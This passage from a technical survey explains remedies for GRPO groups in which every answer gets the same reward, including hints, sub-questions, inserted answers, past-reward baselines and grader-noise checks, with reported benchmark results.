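Developers can avoid many uniform groups by choosing queries that the policy solves about half the time. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) ranks problems by the average squared advantage. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, this average is *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers in the group. With eight answers, the priority is 0.25 for four correct answers, 0.23 for three or five, and 0.19 for two or six. New problems start at 0.2, so training reaches them only after the policy has largely learned the problems in the middle range. A problem with no correct answers has a priority of zero.

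This delays hard queries, but the delay can be useful if practice on easier queries teaches the skills that the hard ones require. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on a graph-search task that their model never solved at first. Training on the hard version alone failed, as did adding rewards for progress, assigning credit to individual steps and encouraging more varied answers. Mixing in easier versions let the model learn. Adding only very easy versions wasn't enough, but adding all the available easier versions worked, so the researchers didn't have to find the right difficulty.

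Their experiments cover only this task, and they had to write their own versions of the competing methods. A smaller graph is also easy to make, but an easier version of a research question may not require the same skills.

### Helping the policy when every answer is wrong

If the policy never solves a problem, developers can give it part of the solution. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) took 595 competition-style problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. For each problem, they added the first 20% of a reference solution to the prompt and sampled eight answers. If all eight failed, they tried 40%, and so on up to the full solution. They then trained the policy on both the original problems and the versions with the shortest successful hint.

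A policy trained this way may learn to continue a given solution without learning to start one. To correct for this, Agrawal and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution by the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{probability of the token without the hint}}{\text{probability of the token with the hint}}$$

The numerator comes from the policy being updated and the denominator from the policy that wrote the answer. An answer that depended heavily on the hint therefore counts for less.

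Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the weight is computed over a whole answer, correct answers have an average weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the success rate without the hint and *q* is the rate with it. If a hint raises success from 0.1% to 50%, that average is only 0.002. An exact correction would therefore give the policy the same tiny average gradient as training without hints, though it would depend less on lucky samples. Their method instead corrects each token separately and clips the ratios, so it can learn more from hinted successes than the exact version.

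The table shows how often the policies solved a problem in one attempt. "Hints only" is Agrawal and colleagues' reimplementation of POPE, an earlier method.

| Policy | Training | Hard training problems | Average of three test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| | Hints only | 6.8% | 30.3% |
| | Hints with correction | 6.2% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 1.0% | 23.5% |
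| | Hints only | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| | Hints with correction | 1.3% | 25.2% |

Hints helped on problems that ordinary GRPO barely improved, but the larger policy still failed on more than 90% of attempts. The correction helped on the test sets but not on the hard training problems. For the smaller policy, it removed almost all of the gain on those problems, although those results come from a single run.

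*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also gives the policy the start of a solution, and varies its length to get close to half of the answers correct. Both kinds of hint require a reference solution and a grader that can identify correct completions.

#### Smaller questions on the way to the answer

Hints can also be questions. In SCOPE-RL, a method developed by Liu and colleagues, the policy first attempts the original problem eight times. If fewer than half the answers are correct, it tries again with a prepared series of sub-questions that lead up to the problem. The prompt doesn't include the answers to the sub-questions, but the checker has them.

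Half the reward is for the sub-questions and half for the final answer. A sub-question counts only if the policy has answered all the earlier ones correctly. With four sub-questions, a policy that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, whatever it answers afterwards. Failed attempts at the final problem can therefore earn different rewards.

This stage of training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four test sets to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO. The method could suit research reports with checkable intermediate facts, but a learned grader marking the sub-answers could make mistakes there too.

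#### Inserting the correct answer

Developers can also add a correct answer to the group directly. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, trained a model to choose which of two descriptions better matched a person's emotions in a video. When all four sampled choices were wrong, they added the correct one and set the advantages by hand:

$$A_{\text{wrong}}=-u,\qquad A_{\text{correct}}=+u,\qquad u=1-\pi(\text{correct choice})$$

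The update was larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the correct choice. Adding this step to an otherwise identical method raised the average score on pairs with deliberately inserted errors from 85.6% to 88.2%. With a simpler reward, the gain was only 0.6 points.

Huang and colleagues already had the correct label, so this update doesn't depend on whether the grader can recognise the inserted answer, and it is closer to supervised training. The result does depend on the grader if developers add an expert's report to a group and let the grader score it. If the grader gives the expert's report the same score as the others, there is no update. If it gives a lower score, the update pushes the policy away from the better report.

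### Adding wrong answers when every answer is correct

Uniform groups also appear when the policy has mastered a query. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 4,300 mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. They tested several ways of restoring differences in reward, and the most successful was to have the policy write two deliberately incorrect solutions for each group of eight.

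The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Change to training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Three imaginary answers with zero reward | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| More varied sampling (Mixed-CUTS) | 30.9 | 36.8 |
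| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Added score from a judge of reasoning quality | 30.0 | 38.2 |

The solutions with changed final answers show why a difference in reward isn't enough. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so marking these solutions wrong also pushed the policy away from the sound reasoning in them. In solutions that were already wrong when the policy wrote them, the error was more likely to be in the reasoning.

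Two tests of Mixed-CUTS gave conflicting results. The method samples half of each group of answers normally and the other half by choosing evenly among the model's most likely next tokens. In the original test, *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported that Qwen3-4B reached 41.7% accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems with Mixed-CUTS and 26.6% with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tested the method, it reached 10.7%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO.

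Training data may explain part of the gap, since Liang and colleagues trained on the full MATH training set, not just the problems the model always solved. Their method also needs some of the unusual answers to be wrong. If every answer is correct, their advantage formula gives zero no matter how much the solutions differ.

These methods can make easy queries useful again, but they don't directly help with hard ones. They could still be relevant when a lenient judge gives every answer full marks, because developers know that the deliberately wrong solutions are wrong. However, all the other answers, including any wrong ones the judge missed, would get the same positive advantage.

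### Giving uniform groups a non-zero advantage

Another option is to compare a group with past results instead of only with itself. BV-Blend, the method of Chang and colleagues, sorts queries into clusters of similar ones and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. It then mixes these with the current group's mean and variance:

$$b=w\mu_{\text{past}}+(1-w)\mu,\qquad s=\sqrt{w\sigma_{\text{past}}^2+(1-w)\sigma^2},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-b}{s+\delta}$$

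The weight *w* is larger when the cluster's past average is more certain. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and the policy has solved 30% of past attempts in the cluster. Each of eight new answers then gets an advantage of −0.59 if all eight fail, or +1.37 if all eight succeed.

These advantages don't indicate which of the eight failures came closest. They can still teach the policy something over many groups if it sometimes succeeds, because moving away from failures then means moving towards successes. If every answer in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −*c*, the average contribution of such groups is

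$$c\,G(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

where ∇*p* is the direction that increases the policy's chance of success. For a policy that almost never succeeds, ∇*p* is usually close to zero, so the updates mostly add noise.

In tests with an exact checker, BV-Blend raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics scores to 51.7%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. Chang and colleagues found the clearest improvements on the two hardest of four difficulty levels. The gain depends heavily on the weighting, since fixing *w* at 0.5 lowered the average to 43.7%. They note that the method offers little signal if the cluster's past rewards don't vary either.

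The virtual rewards of He et al. work similarly. When every answer in a group is wrong, the method adds as many as eight imaginary rewards, each no higher than 0.1, which gives all the real answers the same negative advantage. Using the method only on all-wrong groups raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 58.6% to 63.2%. Using it only on all-correct groups raised accuracy to 60.8%, and using it on both raised it to 67.2%.

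Yang and colleagues' results with imaginary zeros seem to contradict this, since the 4-billion-parameter policy did worse than with GRPO for every number of zeros they tried. However, they trained only on problems the model had always solved. He and colleagues used problems of intermediate difficulty, where most groups had mixed rewards and could correct a misleading update.

### Leaving out the division by the standard deviation

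Subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps GRPO from magnifying noise, but it doesn't show which answer is better, and a group whose answers all get the same reward still provides no signal. Dr. GRPO, the basic method that failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, already leaves out this division.

The choice also affects lucky successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) divides the policy's chance of success into two parts:

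$$p=p_r+p_g$$

where *p<sub>r</sub>* is the chance of reaching the correct answer through reasoning and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the chance of reaching it any other way, such as guessing. If *p<sub>r</sub>* is 1% and *p<sub>g</sub>* is 4%, four out of five successes don't come from reasoning, although an exact checker rewards them all.

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a single success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in a group where half succeed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lone success counts only about twice as much. This reduces the damage from a lucky guess, but also the influence of a rare success that came from real reasoning.

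### Which results carry over to a learned grader

Dividing by the standard deviation works the same way for any grader, so leaving out the division should also limit noise from a reward model. Dropping groups should save computation too, but a filter for exact ties would keep almost every group a reward model scores, so developers need a different test.

To find near-ties, developers need to compare the raw reward differences with the grader's noise, rather than look at the advantages. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) monitors the share of advantages smaller than 0.1, but GRPO's division gives even near-ties large advantages, so this measure would not detect them.

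Resampling depends more on accurate rewards. Suppose the policy always fails a query and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers. About a third of groups of eight will then contain at least one accepted answer. A filter will drop the correctly graded groups and keep the ones with grading mistakes, so every remaining update for that query will reinforce a wrong answer.

A group with a balanced mix of rewards can still mislead training. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which the grader treats the most common answer among 32 attempts as correct. If 18 attempts share a wrong answer and ten are right, GRPO gives those 18 an advantage of +0.88 and the right ones −1.13. The paper adds that rejecting the wrong majority isn't enough, because the group may have no signal left without a correct answer to reward instead.

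Choosing queries by their average reward has a similar weakness. If a lenient judge gives full marks to every answer on a hard query, the query looks too easy and drops out. Baselines from past rewards could also bring differences between queries back into the advantages, where they normally cancel out. If a judge scores one type of question low regardless of the answer, every answer to it could get a negative advantage. In Landesberg's experiment, most of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between queries.

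Two of these studies included a learned grader in the reward. Yang and colleagues added a learned grader's score to the exact checker's. Their reward model helped both policies, while the judge of reasoning quality helped the smaller policy and slightly hurt the larger. In a second stage of SCOPE-RL, Liu and colleagues had an LLM judge label each step of a correct answer, for instance as useful or redundant. The answer's reward depended on these labels and the number of steps, so correct answers could earn different rewards. This stage raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 66.4% with one set of training problems and from 62.4% to 64.8% with another. In both studies, an exact checker still decided whether answers were correct, so neither shows how the other remedies would work with a learned grader alone.

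### Deciding what to change

Developers can use a sample of hard queries to find out what needs changing. The following procedure is an untested suggestion based on these results.

1. **Score the same answers again**, rewording them first if the grader is a reward model. If one answer's scores vary as much as the scores of different answers, the ranking is mostly noise.

2. **Get an independent ranking.** People or a stronger grader should rank the answers without seeing the original scores. A stronger grader may need a reference solution or tools to find differences that the first one missed. People should check some of its rankings, since language models can share the same mistakes.

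3. **Compare the two rankings and choose a remedy.**

| Independent ranking | Original grader | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers are better | Ranks them correctly, with small but repeatable gaps | Nothing in the grader; keep the division so that the gaps count |
| Some answers are better | Ties them, or ranks them randomly or wrongly | The grader; leave these queries out until it improves |
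| All are about equally bad | Any scores | The policy's samples, using hints, sub-questions, correct answers or practice on easier versions |
| All are about equally good | Any scores | The query set, by adding harder queries |
| The people ranking them can't agree | Any scores | The query set, by choosing queries with answers that someone can assess |

Before using compute to get better samples, developers should check that the grader scores known good answers above the policy's failed attempts. If it doesn't, they can still use those answers for supervised training or set the advantages themselves, as Huang and colleagues did. If they want to train on the grader's scores, they need to fix the grader first.
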